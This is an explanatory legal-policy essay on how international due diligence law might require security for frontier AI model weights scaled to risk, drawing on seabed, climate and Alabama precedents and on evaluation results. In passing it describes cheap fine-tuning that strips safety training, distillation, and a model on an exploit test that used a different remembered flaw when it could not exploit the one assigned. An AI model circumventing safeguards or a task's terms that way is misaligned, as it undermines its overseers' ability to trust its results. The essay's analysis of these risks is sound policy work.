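# How much security the law could require for frontier AI model weights: due diligence that rises with risk

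## What does it mean to owe a standard of care over model weights?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training and that encode its abilities. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models existing when it is built. Its weights take up terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run and alter the model. Developers, the companies that train these models, therefore guard the weights. How much security the law could require of them is a newer question.

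International law already holds states to due diligence, a degree of effort to prevent harm that grows with the risk. Applying that standard to model weights requires working out how much effort it would demand of developers and the states that supervise them, and whether a court could measure that effort against a published scale, such as the five security levels that RAND (2024), an American research organisation, drew up for AI companies.

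### What a copy gives its holder

Training begins with an architecture, a structure of calculations whose numbers have no useful values yet. The developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to have a finished model process a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Those estimates are old, and newer models have long overtaken the ones they describe, but a thief today would still avoid the expense of training. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and computers to run the model on, and the architecture is simple enough for an engineer to memorize and might be worked out from the weights anyway.

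Most users reach a model through a website, or by connecting their own software to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), and never receive a copy of the weights. The developer can therefore block some requests, keep records of the rest and close an account that looks dangerous. It can do none of this when someone else runs their own copy of the weights.

Filters on the developer's servers block some requests, but a thief who takes the weights can leave those filters behind. The developer also trains the model to refuse requests, and this training stays with the weights but can be undone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI models, collects the experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues needed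 roughly a hundred examples for a similar attack. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can weaken the safeguards even when the new data are harmless. Llama 2 is an old model, so the $200 figure may not apply exactly to newer ones, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove.

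Protections can also be removed from a model that users can reach only through a provider. Zhan and colleagues, in the same collection of experiments, stripped them from a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service. A provider can respond by closing the account and repairing the service, but it cannot do this for a copy of the weights on someone else's machine, or monitor how that copy is used. Misuse is harder to prevent and trace when a model's weights are public, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. It may be harder still after a theft, since the developer may not know who holds the copy or that one exists.

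Model weights have already leaked, though not yet those of a model that anyone considers catastrophic. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

### Theft, open release and imitation

A developer can also give the weights away. CFG's *Beyond the binary* defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone may freely download and adapt. Someone who downloads a copy can do everything a thief could do with a stolen one, so the danger may be the same or greater. After a theft, a court can ask whether the developer's security was good enough, but after a deliberate release it can only ask whether the developer should have released the weights. RAND leaves published models out of its analysis because securing particular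 copies has no value once everyone can have one.

People still disagree about whether developers should be free to make that choice. *MAIAM* reports that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor and act as capabilities grow. Among companies, Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, while NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face favour open ones.

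A duty to secure weights cannot avoid this dispute entirely. A state that required very strong protection for one model while anyone could download an equally dangerous one would struggle to describe its policy as proportionate to risk. RAND holds that the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access. A standard of care over weights therefore assumes that the developer or the state has decided to keep the model closed.

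Imitating a model is different from stealing its weights. In a technique called distillation, a rival sends a great many questions to a model through its ordinary interface, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The rival has to pay for that training, and its model ends up with different weights that reproduce some of the original's behaviour. Because the rival never touches the original weight file, securing the file better does not stop distillation. The useful defences are limits on the number of requests and checks on who is making them. A developer could therefore guard its weights very well and still lose ground to imitators, and a judge assessing how well it guarded them would have no reason to hold that against it.

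### The warehouse

Suppose a company stores blasting explosives in a warehouse near a national border. In one case, the warehouse has strong locks, an alarm and a night guard, but a skilled gang still breaks in and steals crates of explosives. In the other, the staff go home with the loading door open and a passer-by takes the same crates. The people living nearby are in equal danger in both cases.

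If the company owed an *obligation of result*, a duty to bring about an outcome, it would be in breach both times because explosives went missing. If it owed an *obligation of conduct*, a duty to make the required effort, it would be in breach only for the open door. The *standard of care* is the level of precaution against which a judge measures that effort.

In international law, due diligence is an obligation of conduct. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, uses the language of international courts to say that a state must "deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". (Penelope Ridings is special rapporteur on due diligence for the United Nations' International Law Commission.) This standard requires much more than having some security in place, but it doesn't require a guarantee against theft. It also leaves open which security measures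 are adequate. Measures that stop amateurs will not stop an organized gang, so a judge would want to know which thieves the company should have expected, what protections were on the market and what the company was protecting.

Businesses also use the term, as when a company "does due diligence" on a firm it wants to buy. McDonald (2019), then a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, separates *doing* due diligence, a general effort to reduce risk, from *acting with* due diligence, which can be a legal standard and is the only sense that matters for weights.

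The wording of the rule determines whether a developer that secures its weights carelessly is in breach even if no one steals them. McDonald reads the treaty clause on pollution in the *Pulp Mills* case, which Argentina brought over a mill on the river it shares with Uruguay, as requiring both a lack of diligence and actual pollution for a breach. Under a similar clause, a careless developer would not be in breach unless its weights were stolen. A domestic licence could still penalise the carelessness itself, and a regulator who cares about prevention would presumably want it to.

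The distinction between conduct and result is also not sharp. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, argues that where a rule establishes what diligence requires, performing that conduct becomes the result. If the warehouse licence specifies a lock of a certain grade, the company must have that lock, and trying to get one is not enough. It still has not promised that nobody will ever break in. A legal duty to reach a given security level for model weights could work the same way.

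### Careful about what?

A duty to be careful makes little sense without a rule specifying what the care should prevent. For the warehouse, that rule would be an explosives statute. In international law, it is called the *primary obligation*, and due diligence is the standard for how hard the state must try to comply with it.

McDonald's main claim is that due diligence binds a state only through such a rule. His leading example is *Corfu Channel*, the 1949 judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the court found that Albania must have known of the minefield and should have warned the ships. It based the duty to warn on elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and a rule that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other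 states' rights. McDonald argues that Albania owed diligence only because of these rules.

Others read the words about the use of territory as a general duty of diligence in their own right. Ridings reports that many states rely on those words when they explain how international law applies in cyberspace. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists at least three views: due diligence as a principle of international law, as a stand-alone obligation, and as a standard of conduct. McDonald wrote as a government lawyer and openly wanted to keep states free of a broad new duty, which is a reason to read him with some care. But his view has gained support, and the ICJ itself described due diligence as a standard of conduct in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. That is the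 safer basis for an argument about weights, since it does not depend on a general duty whose existence states still dispute.

The cost of the safer footing is that somebody has to find the primary obligation.

### The state and the developer

International law binds states, which owe each other due diligence, but it generally does not bind AI companies directly. A company's duties come from its own state's domestic law, through statutes, licence conditions, regulators' orders and the ordinary law of negligence. Confusing these two layers of duty is probably the easiest mistake to make in this area.

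The state's power over companies within its reach links the layers. ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011) set out this mechanism for deep-sea mining. In a more recent example, as Ridings recounts the 2025 climate opinion, a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private actors' greenhouse gas emissions. The state is then responsible for its own failure to regulate, and the company's emissions are not attributed to it.

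Luo (2026), in *From Compute to Coercion*, applies the same structure to firms that rent out computing power for AI. Luo proposes that states regulate these firms, with duties that depend on the severity and likelihood of harm, what the provider knows, how much it controls and what means it reasonably has. Luo expressly does not claim that the providers bear a general duty of due diligence under international law. The proposal concerns computing power rather than weights, but the legal problem is much the same.

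In the warehouse example, either the company or the state can be in breach without the other. Suppose the state licenses explosives stores, sets sensible conditions and sends inspectors, and one night the staff leave the door open. The company has broken its licence, but the state has quite possibly done all it had to, and the country across the border may have no claim against it. If the state had never regulated explosives, the company that left the door open would have no licence to breach, though it might still lose a negligence suit at home. The state, however, might have to answer to its neighbour for the missing law. And if the gang got past good locks that a good law required, it may be that neither the company nor the state is in breach, however bad the explosion.

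A developer does not violate international law merely by losing its weights, and neither does its government. The developer is still bound by any security condition in its licence, even though due diligence under international law is a duty of states.

### An answer by analogy

As of October 2026, no court appears to have applied due diligence to the security of model weights. Any answer has to rely on analogies to minefields, polluted rivers, seabed mining and emissions, and these analogies have weak points.

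According to UNIDIR, due diligence applies in practice when a state has power over the source of a risk and either knows of the risk or should anticipate it. A state that hosts a frontier developer plausibly meets both conditions, because it can license and inspect the company and the possibility of theft is well known.

It is harder to show that the obligation covers the kind of harm stolen weights could cause. The ICJ's climate opinion dealt with environmental damage, which would not include using stolen weights to attack a foreign hospital's computers. Ridings (2026) points out in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* that the court did not expressly say whether a broader obligation covers other harms to the rights and interests of states.

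Cyber norms offer limited guidance here, although cyberspace looks like the closer parallel. A UN group of governmental experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts by digital means. That norm is voluntary, though some states argue that a binding rule exists. UNIDIR lists its legal status, the conduct it calls for, the required knowledge and the threshold of harm as unsettled. The norm also addresses attacks launched from a state's territory, whereas a weight theft usually involves an intrusion into systems in the developer's state.

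Pollution from a factory reaches the neighbour without anyone else's help, but stolen weights do harm only when a further wrongdoer, perhaps in a third country, uses them. A state can still be responsible when someone else does the harm. In the *Tehran Hostages* case, the ICJ held Iran responsible for failing to protect the American embassy from attackers who were not, at first, acting for the state, because Iran knew of the danger and had the capacity to act. But Iran had a duty to protect the embassy itself, whereas a duty to secure weights would have to extend to strangers abroad whom the theft puts at risk, so the link between the state's failure and the harm is less direct.

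The ICJ has discouraged casual borrowing of standards from other areas of law. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, it said that the content of a duty to prevent varies from one instrument to another, and it declined to lay down a general approach for all of them. Oyarzábal, who sits on the International Law Commission, similarly worries about treating environmental law as the template for everything else. The Commission took up due diligence as a topic only in 2025 and received its first report in 2026. Its *Due diligence in international law* (2026) lists the final outcome as work in progress.

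The exercise is still worthwhile, but these points affect which analogy it should rely on most. The best candidate for a primary obligation is the duty to prevent significant harm to other states, although it is uncertain how far that duty extends beyond the environment. It already covers dangerous activities by private actors, and courts have explained how the required effort rises with the danger mainly in cases about this duty.

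## Why does the required diligence rise with risk?

To show that the law requires more diligence for riskier activities, lawyers usually cite an advisory opinion on seabed mining. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) issued it in February 2011. The opinion concerned mining in the Area, the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, where a private company may mine only if a state sponsors it.

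Nauru, a Pacific island state without the money or technology to mine the seabed itself, sponsored a mining company in 2008. It then came to fear that liability for the company could cost more than the country had. In 2010 it proposed that the International Seabed Authority, which administers the Area, ask the Chamber for guidance. The Authority's Council replaced Nauru's draft with three more abstract questions: what obligations a sponsoring state has, how far it is liable when the company breaks the rules, and what measures it must take to fulfil its responsibility.

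A government that hosts a frontier AI developer could ask much the same questions. It too lets a private company do something risky within its borders, knowing that people in other countries may suffer if the company is careless.

### The responsibility to ensure

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a sponsoring state has the "responsibility to ensure" that its company follows the mining rules. ITLOS's Chamber treated the meaning of that phrase as the central issue in the first question, and placed the duty between a guarantee and no duty at all. Nauru would not have to answer for every breach its contractor committed, but it also could not avoid the duty by replying that international law doesn't normally treat a private company's acts as the state's own. The Chamber observed that treaties often use "ensure" for duties between these extremes, and that the French and Spanish verbs,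 *veiller à* and *velar*, convey the idea of diligence more clearly than the English one does.

In paragraph 110 of the opinion, the Chamber described the duty as one of "best possible efforts", a phrase Ridings repeats. The sponsoring state must try that hard to make the company comply, but a breach by the company does not automatically put the state in breach. Much of the effort consists of adopting laws, regulations and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance. Under the Convention, a state that has adopted such measures is not liable for damage the company causes by breaking the rules.

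The Chamber relied on the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) to connect due diligence with obligations of conduct. The court held in paragraph 187 that a duty to adopt and enforce regulatory or administrative measures is an obligation of conduct. It was interpreting a treaty that required Argentina and Uruguay to coordinate measures to protect the ecological balance of their shared river. The court found that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform, notify and negotiate before the mills went ahead, but that Argentina had not proved a breach of the duty to protect the water.

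Paragraph 187 of *Pulp Mills* does not make the required effort depend on the danger. The Chamber drew the obligation of conduct from that judgment but added the sentence about riskier activities itself.

### Paragraph 117

That sentence comes in paragraph 117, after the Chamber concedes that the content of due diligence is hard to describe precisely. The Chamber calls due diligence a "variable concept". It can change over time, because new scientific or technological knowledge may make measures that were once adequate inadequate, and it can also change with the risk of the activity.

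ITLOS's Chamber illustrated the second kind of change with the stages of mining. Prospecting, the preliminary search for deposits, is generally less risky than exploration, and exploration is less risky than exploitation, the recovery of minerals. It said the standard might also differ between minerals, for example between polymetallic nodules and sulphides or cobalt-rich crusts. The Chamber concluded: "The standard of due diligence has to be more severe for the riskier activities."

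This is only a ranking. The Chamber did not say how much more severe the standard becomes at each stage, or how anyone would measure the difference. It also cited no earlier authority for the sentence. Even the lowest stage fits awkwardly, because prospecting requires no sponsor and so falls outside the activities that the three questions covered. (The Chamber had said earlier that parts of its opinion might apply to prospecting anyway.)

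Ranking models by risk would support requiring more security from a developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon than from one whose model can only write product descriptions. The ranking would not determine whether the first developer should have to meet the third or the fifth of RAND's five security levels.

### The *Alabama*

The Chamber did not say why effort should rise with risk, but one reason is that an expensive precaution may be wasteful against a small danger and worth its price against a large one. A single required level of effort would either burden harmless activities or let people handle deadly ones carelessly. Another reason is fairness between states, since people across the border bear part of the danger although they did not agree to the activity and may earn nothing from it.

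Arbitrators relied on something like the second reason in 1872. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, although Britain was neutral. The American minister in London warned the British government what the ship was for, but the ship left the Mersey in July 1862, took on guns in the Azores and captured or destroyed dozens of Northern merchant ships. In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, Britain and the United States agreed that the arbitrators would apply a rule requiring neutral governments to use "due diligence" to stop such ships. Britain accepted the rule for the arbitration but denied that it had been the law in 1862.

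The parties then disagreed about what the phrase meant. Britain argued that it meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The United States argued that it meant diligence in proportion to the importance of the subject and the strength of the state exercising it. The tribunal took a view much closer to the American one, holding that neutral governments had to exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that their failure would create for either side in the war. It awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold.

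The *Alabama* case resembles weight theft more closely than river pollution does in one respect. A private company built something dangerous on a state's territory, it left the country, and someone else used it to do harm. But the shipyard was working for the Confederacy, whereas a developer whose weights are stolen is a victim. The case also differs in that Britain had warnings about a particular ship, and Britain and the United States had agreed in writing which rule applied.

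The case was part of the wider development of due diligence. Ridings's outline of the topic for the International Law Commission, *La diligence due en droit international* (2024), traces the concept to nineteenth-century state practice and arbitral awards on neutrality and on the protection of foreigners and their property.

The Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies international law, later applied the idea to dangerous industry. Article 3 of its 2001 articles on hazardous activities requires the state where an activity occurs to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least minimise the risk. The Commission explained in its commentary that this duty does not guarantee that no harm will occur, and ITLOS's Chamber quoted that explanation in 2011. The Commission also wrote that the degree of care should be proportional to the degree of hazard,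 and that exceptionally hazardous activities require much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement. The Chamber's sentence therefore had a long history, although the Chamber cited none of it at that point.

### When the standard becomes stringent

The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) turned the ranking into a more general rule that the required conduct becomes more demanding as the probability and seriousness of the possible harm increase. Both a small chance of a terrible outcome and a large chance of a moderate one can therefore matter. The court gave no formula for combining probability and seriousness, so careful judges could presumably weigh them differently.

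It also described the standard for preventing harm to the climate as "stringent". The law of the sea tribunal had used the same word a year earlier, in its 2024 opinion on greenhouse gases and the ocean. Both opinions are advisory, so they carry great authority but do not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case.

The diligence required of a state normally depends on that state's circumstances, but the ICJ thought it could also identify a general standard if the overall character of the risk allowed this. Climate change met that condition because the science had established the risk beyond dispute and every state both contributed to it and was exposed to it. The risk was also urgent. The court therefore called for a stringent standard and a "heightened degree of vigilance and prevention".

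Elsewhere in the opinion, the International Court of Justice held states' plans for cutting emissions to a stringent standard because the threat is so serious. It also held the measures that carry out those plans to this standard, citing scientific findings that the damage grows with every increment of warming. Under this standard, a state must do its utmost to make its plan as ambitious as it can, and then make its best efforts to carry it out.

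The court's detailed list of the elements of due diligence added some that would matter for computer security. New scientific or technological knowledge can raise the standard, as the Chamber had already said. The court expects states to use readily available technologies to address a risk, although the cost may affect what is reasonable for a given state. States must also seek out the information they need to judge how likely and how serious the harm is. A government that never asked how its developers protect their weights would struggle to meet this requirement.

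### Richer and poorer states

Nauru's original worry was that it could not afford the responsibilities of sponsoring seabed mining. The International Court of Justice treats a state's means as a key factor in how much diligence it owes, because the duty is to use "all the means at its disposal" and some states have far more means than others. It quoted the International Law Commission's 2001 commentary, which distinguishes the care expected of a state with a developed economy and highly evolved institutions from that expected of a state with fewer of these advantages.

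Developed states therefore have to meet a more demanding standard on climate change. The court also considered each state's actual circumstances, not just whether it is labelled "developed" or "developing", and the standard rises as a country grows richer. A poor state still has to do what it can, and cannot use its limited means to justify undue delay or a general exemption. But if it cannot obtain or act on the relevant science, its failure to take a precaution may not be a breach.

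If the law sets a lower standard for poorer states, companies that can choose where to operate might pick those states for their light supervision. In its 2011 opinion, the Seabed Chamber warned against such sponsors "of convenience" and held that a sponsor's obligations apply equally to developing and developed states. It allowed for differences mainly where a particular rule provides for them, as the precautionary approach does when it refers to states' capabilities.

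This is hard to reconcile with the climate opinion, but a difference between the activities probably explains some of the tension. Every country emits greenhouse gases and none can simply stop, whereas no country has to sponsor a seabed mine or host a frontier developer. A state that cannot supervise such a company can turn it away. That is an argument for a fairly high minimum standard for weights wherever they are stored, including in a small country that has no developer of its own but rents out the data centres.

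The issue is mostly theoretical for now because the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China. Both countries have large economies and capable intelligence services, which raises the standard they must meet. Oyarzábal similarly argues that the more technologically capable a state is, the more it ought to know. A government that routinely tracks foreign hacking groups could not easily claim that an attempt to steal its developers' weights was unforeseeable.

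Capacity here means the state's capacity. The opinions do not establish that a small developer may guard a dangerous model less carefully than a large one, and each state would have to settle that question in its domestic law. If the standard is based on the danger to others, a company's lack of money is not a good reason to lower it.

### Which duty would it attach to?

To complain about stolen weights, a state would still have to name the rule the other state broke. McDonald denies that any general duty of due diligence exists, so on his view the complaining state would have to find a more specific duty.

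Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias are more optimistic. In *"Cyber Due Diligence"* (2021), they argue that a patchwork of existing duties already applies to harmful operations in cyberspace. It includes the *Corfu Channel* duty, the duty to prevent significant harm across borders, and duties to protect people under human rights law and the law of armed conflict. They criticise what they regard as an all-or-nothing debate, in which either states have agreed on a special rule of cyber due diligence or they owe each other no diligence online.

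Coco and Dias disagree with McDonald less than it seems, because their argument does not need a single general duty. The harder question is whether a duty that states developed for minefields or factory smoke extends to computers by default, or only once states have accepted that it does. Coco and Dias make a reasonable case that old rules normally cover new technology. McDonald's caution is more persuasive about what states have agreed to, and a court would probably want some evidence of that agreement before it held a government responsible.

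Even if Coco and Dias are right, much of their patchwork of duties fits stolen weights badly. Human rights duties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, while the victims of a theft may be anywhere. The law of armed conflict covers only part of the problem. The *Corfu Channel* duty applies more easily when someone runs the stolen model on servers in the developer's country than when the thieves take it home. That leaves the duty to prevent significant harm.

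The voluntary UN norm on cyber operations covers only what a state "knowingly" allows. A later group of government experts added in 2021 that states are not expected to monitor all digital activity on their territory. *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) treats monitoring as part of the duty to prevent cross-border cyber harm, which would make it harder for a state to plead ignorance.

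It matters whether the law requires a state to know of a specific attack or only of the general danger. Any government with a frontier developer knows that spies and criminals want the weights, but it may not know about an intrusion that is under way. Under the norm, a state could plausibly say that it did not know of the particular wrongful act. Under the duty to prevent significant harm, general knowledge would probably be enough, because that duty requires precautions against a risk before there is evidence of an attack.

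### The Commission's unfinished work

The International Law Commission could eventually settle some of this. Penelope Ridings's first report on due diligence (A/CN.4/792, 4 March 2026) surveys the Commission's past work and the material on due diligence from the late nineteenth century onwards, and identifies questions for later reports. According to the page *International Law Commission* on Ridings's website, the survey shows that due diligence is relevant today, particularly in relation to the ICJ's climate opinion. Papadaki (2026) likewise sees the opinion as "legal scaffolding" for later law and examines its influence on the framing of two new Commission topics.

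In her 2024 outline, Ridings already named the development of AI among the newer fields where due diligence is relevant. The Commission may therefore write its conclusions with AI in mind, though the outline does not establish any duty over AI or model weights.

When the Commission discussed the first report in July 2026, Oyarzábal accepted that environmental and climate law offer the most detailed practice. He objected to using them as a template, arguing that the Commission had shaped due diligence to fit particular subjects and that moving a rule from one of them into general international law might distort it. He wanted a comparison across fields and periods first, to find which elements they share. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had a study group on due diligence that ended, by his account, because it never found a workable method for such comparisons.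 The association's *First Report* (2014) had left out the suppression of cyberattacks.

Oyarzábal also suggested separating three ideas. The foundation would be the broad rule that a state must not allow harmful activities within its jurisdiction or control. The duty of prevention would be the environmental version of that rule, with its own threshold of significant harm and a requirement to assess impacts in advance. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied with the duty of prevention. Under this scheme, someone arguing for a duty to secure model weights could start from the broad rule, but would have to show why the environmental version's threshold and procedures should also apply.

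Governments were due to respond to the first report in a debate starting on 26 October 2026 in the General Assembly's Sixth Committee, which handles legal questions. The committee's agenda item, described in the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission*, covers the Commission's 2025 and 2026 sessions. According to Penelope Ridings's website, states have also been asked for examples of their practice to help with her second report. If governments with frontier developers replied by describing how they supervise weight security, and said that they did so out of legal obligation, their replies would be better evidence than any analogy.

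### Carrying the idea over to weights

Oyarzábal's warning has less force against the link between diligence and risk than against most of environmental law. The *Alabama* tribunal stated the link in a case about warships, more than a century before the climate opinions. The link also follows from the ordinary idea of reasonable effort, which isn't specific to the environment, so it has the strongest case of any part of the standard for applying in other fields.

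The 2001 articles themselves are harder to apply to AI model weights, because the Commission limited them to activities that risk harm across borders through their "physical consequences". A cyberattack with a stolen model does not fit those words as easily as a chemical plant leaking into a river. However, Oyarzábal notes that several states told the ICJ during the climate proceedings that due diligence extends beyond purely environmental harm.

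Measuring the risk is also harder when the danger comes from thieves. Unlike a river threatening a dam, a thief looks for the weakest target, so the chance of theft depends partly on how good a developer's security already is. If a court counted that security when it assessed the risk, a developer with strong protection would appear to need less of it. The sensible starting point is the danger the weights would pose if poorly guarded. The court could then ask whether the precautions were adequate for that danger.

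A state harmed by stolen weights would also have to prove that another government's supervision was deficient, which would be difficult because both that government and the developer have good reasons to keep the details of their security secret. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof, and Argentina's pollution claims failed for lack of evidence.

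The word "stringent" is the hardest part of the ICJ's standard to apply to AI model weights. The court used it for climate change, a risk that decades of research had established beyond dispute and that was already causing damage. Stolen weights might do enormous harm, and under the court's rule, harm that serious could raise the standard even if it were fairly unlikely. Scientific uncertainty would not excuse a state that ignored plausible signs of danger. But a court would need some evidence of how much a thief could do with the model, and nothing published on AI yet has the standing that the climate reports had before the ICJ.

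## How much harm could stolen weights do?

If the required effort grows with the probability and seriousness of harm, a court has to estimate how likely someone is to steal the model weights and how serious the resulting harm would be. The seriousness depends on what a thief could do with the model and how long the copy stays more capable than the models anyone can download for free. The theft is also more serious because the developer cannot take the copy back. Probability and seriousness are linked, because a model that is good at breaking into computers does more harm in a thief's hands and may also help someone carry out the next theft.

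### The chance of a theft

Anthropic concedes in its *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic does not believe that such states are currently prioritising an attempt, and it does not consider the risk higher than for other models on the market. Even so, a developer that has published this assessment could hardly argue that the theft was unforeseeable.

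People who work in the field also take state theft seriously. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible security projects. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important. The ranking does not estimate how likely such attacks are. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. They disclosed this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for its effects.

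Past thefts would be more direct evidence, but they are hard to count because a spy who copies weights has good reason to hide the theft. A short list of public cases would therefore prove little. The leaks RAND lists, from 2023 and 2024, also involved much weaker models than today's.

Other incidents can resemble weight theft but are not examples of it. During a hacking test in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most published models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this as a compromise of another company's systems and mentions no theft of weights. Distillation is not weight theft either, and Anthropic built separate filters into Fable 5 to detect it.

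The chance of theft also changes as attackers get better tools. OpenAI built a test called Sandbox Bench from software resembling some of what it runs internally, including programs that control outgoing network traffic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, broke 10 of the 22 targets, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. An assessment of the chance of theft could therefore go out of date within one generation of models. The result does not mean that Astra could steal its own weights, because OpenAI has further layers of defence behind such software.

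### What the Critical rating measures

OpenAI grades dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy in which Critical ranks above High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, which it had never given a model before.

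A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

One of the tests behind the rating, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the code that fixed each one. The score depends on how far the model gets, from triggering a flaw to running arbitrary code. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that its memory of published flaws inflated the result. On one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 flaws disclosed after its training data ends. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered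 two previously unknown flaws.

Another test came closer to what a capable thief might do. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, but no ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, though the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some normal protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also took less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system.

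Irregular, an outside tester, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is slightly at odds with a rating whose definition refers to hardened systems, though the two groups may mean different things by "hardened". Outsiders cannot easily check, because OpenAI is withholding the names of the products until their makers have fixed the flaws.

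None of these tests measured damage. They show that Astra can find a way into software, but not how many organisations a thief could attack before defenders noticed, or whether the thief could afford to run dozens of agents for days. The tests could also understate the danger. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because further prompting or fine-tuning might bring out more capability, and a thief could spend months on both.

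### The same weights without the safeguards

Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with filters that pass hacking requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It gives vetted partners Mythos 5, which has the same weights but not those filters, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5.

Anthropic's tests give some idea of what the thief would gain. In one, models had to turn known crashes in Firefox into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, so the gap is roughly what stolen weights would add, on this task, to what an ordinary customer can already do. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so neither number predicts the success rate against real users.

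The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tried early versions of Mythos 5 on three "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must work its way through. Anthropic published AISI's findings in the same system card.

Mythos 5 completed "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. No model AISI has tested, including Mythos 5, has completed "Doing Life", a similar network with antivirus software and other basic defences, and the furthest any model got was step 21 of 23. Mythos 5 also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

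AISI concluded that Mythos 5 can attack small, weakly secured company networks once it has access to them. The test networks had no defenders responding to alarms, so they were easier to attack than a well-run network. AISI also chose the target and the starting point, which a thief would have to do themselves. But AISI thought that a larger computing budget would probably have improved the results.

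Anthropic places Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber tiers, which covers models that still need people to complete large-scale operations. Astra is at the top of OpenAI's scale. Each company wrote its own scale and set the thresholds in different places, so a court could not compare the ratings directly or infer from them that Mythos 5 is harmless next to Astra.

### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and says the CB-2 judgment is much less clear than it was for earlier models.

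The best evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each working with an AI specialist and Mythos 5, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and the others were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and the graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, there were only six teams, and because none worked without the model, the time saved is an estimate and not a measurement.

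When five other teams used the model to plan a biological attack, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether any of the designs would work. It rates the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

In an outside review of Anthropic's later CB-2 judgment on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR objected that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. A group that small could miss a dangerous ability as easily as overestimate one, so its findings are weaker evidence whether they are reassuring or alarming.

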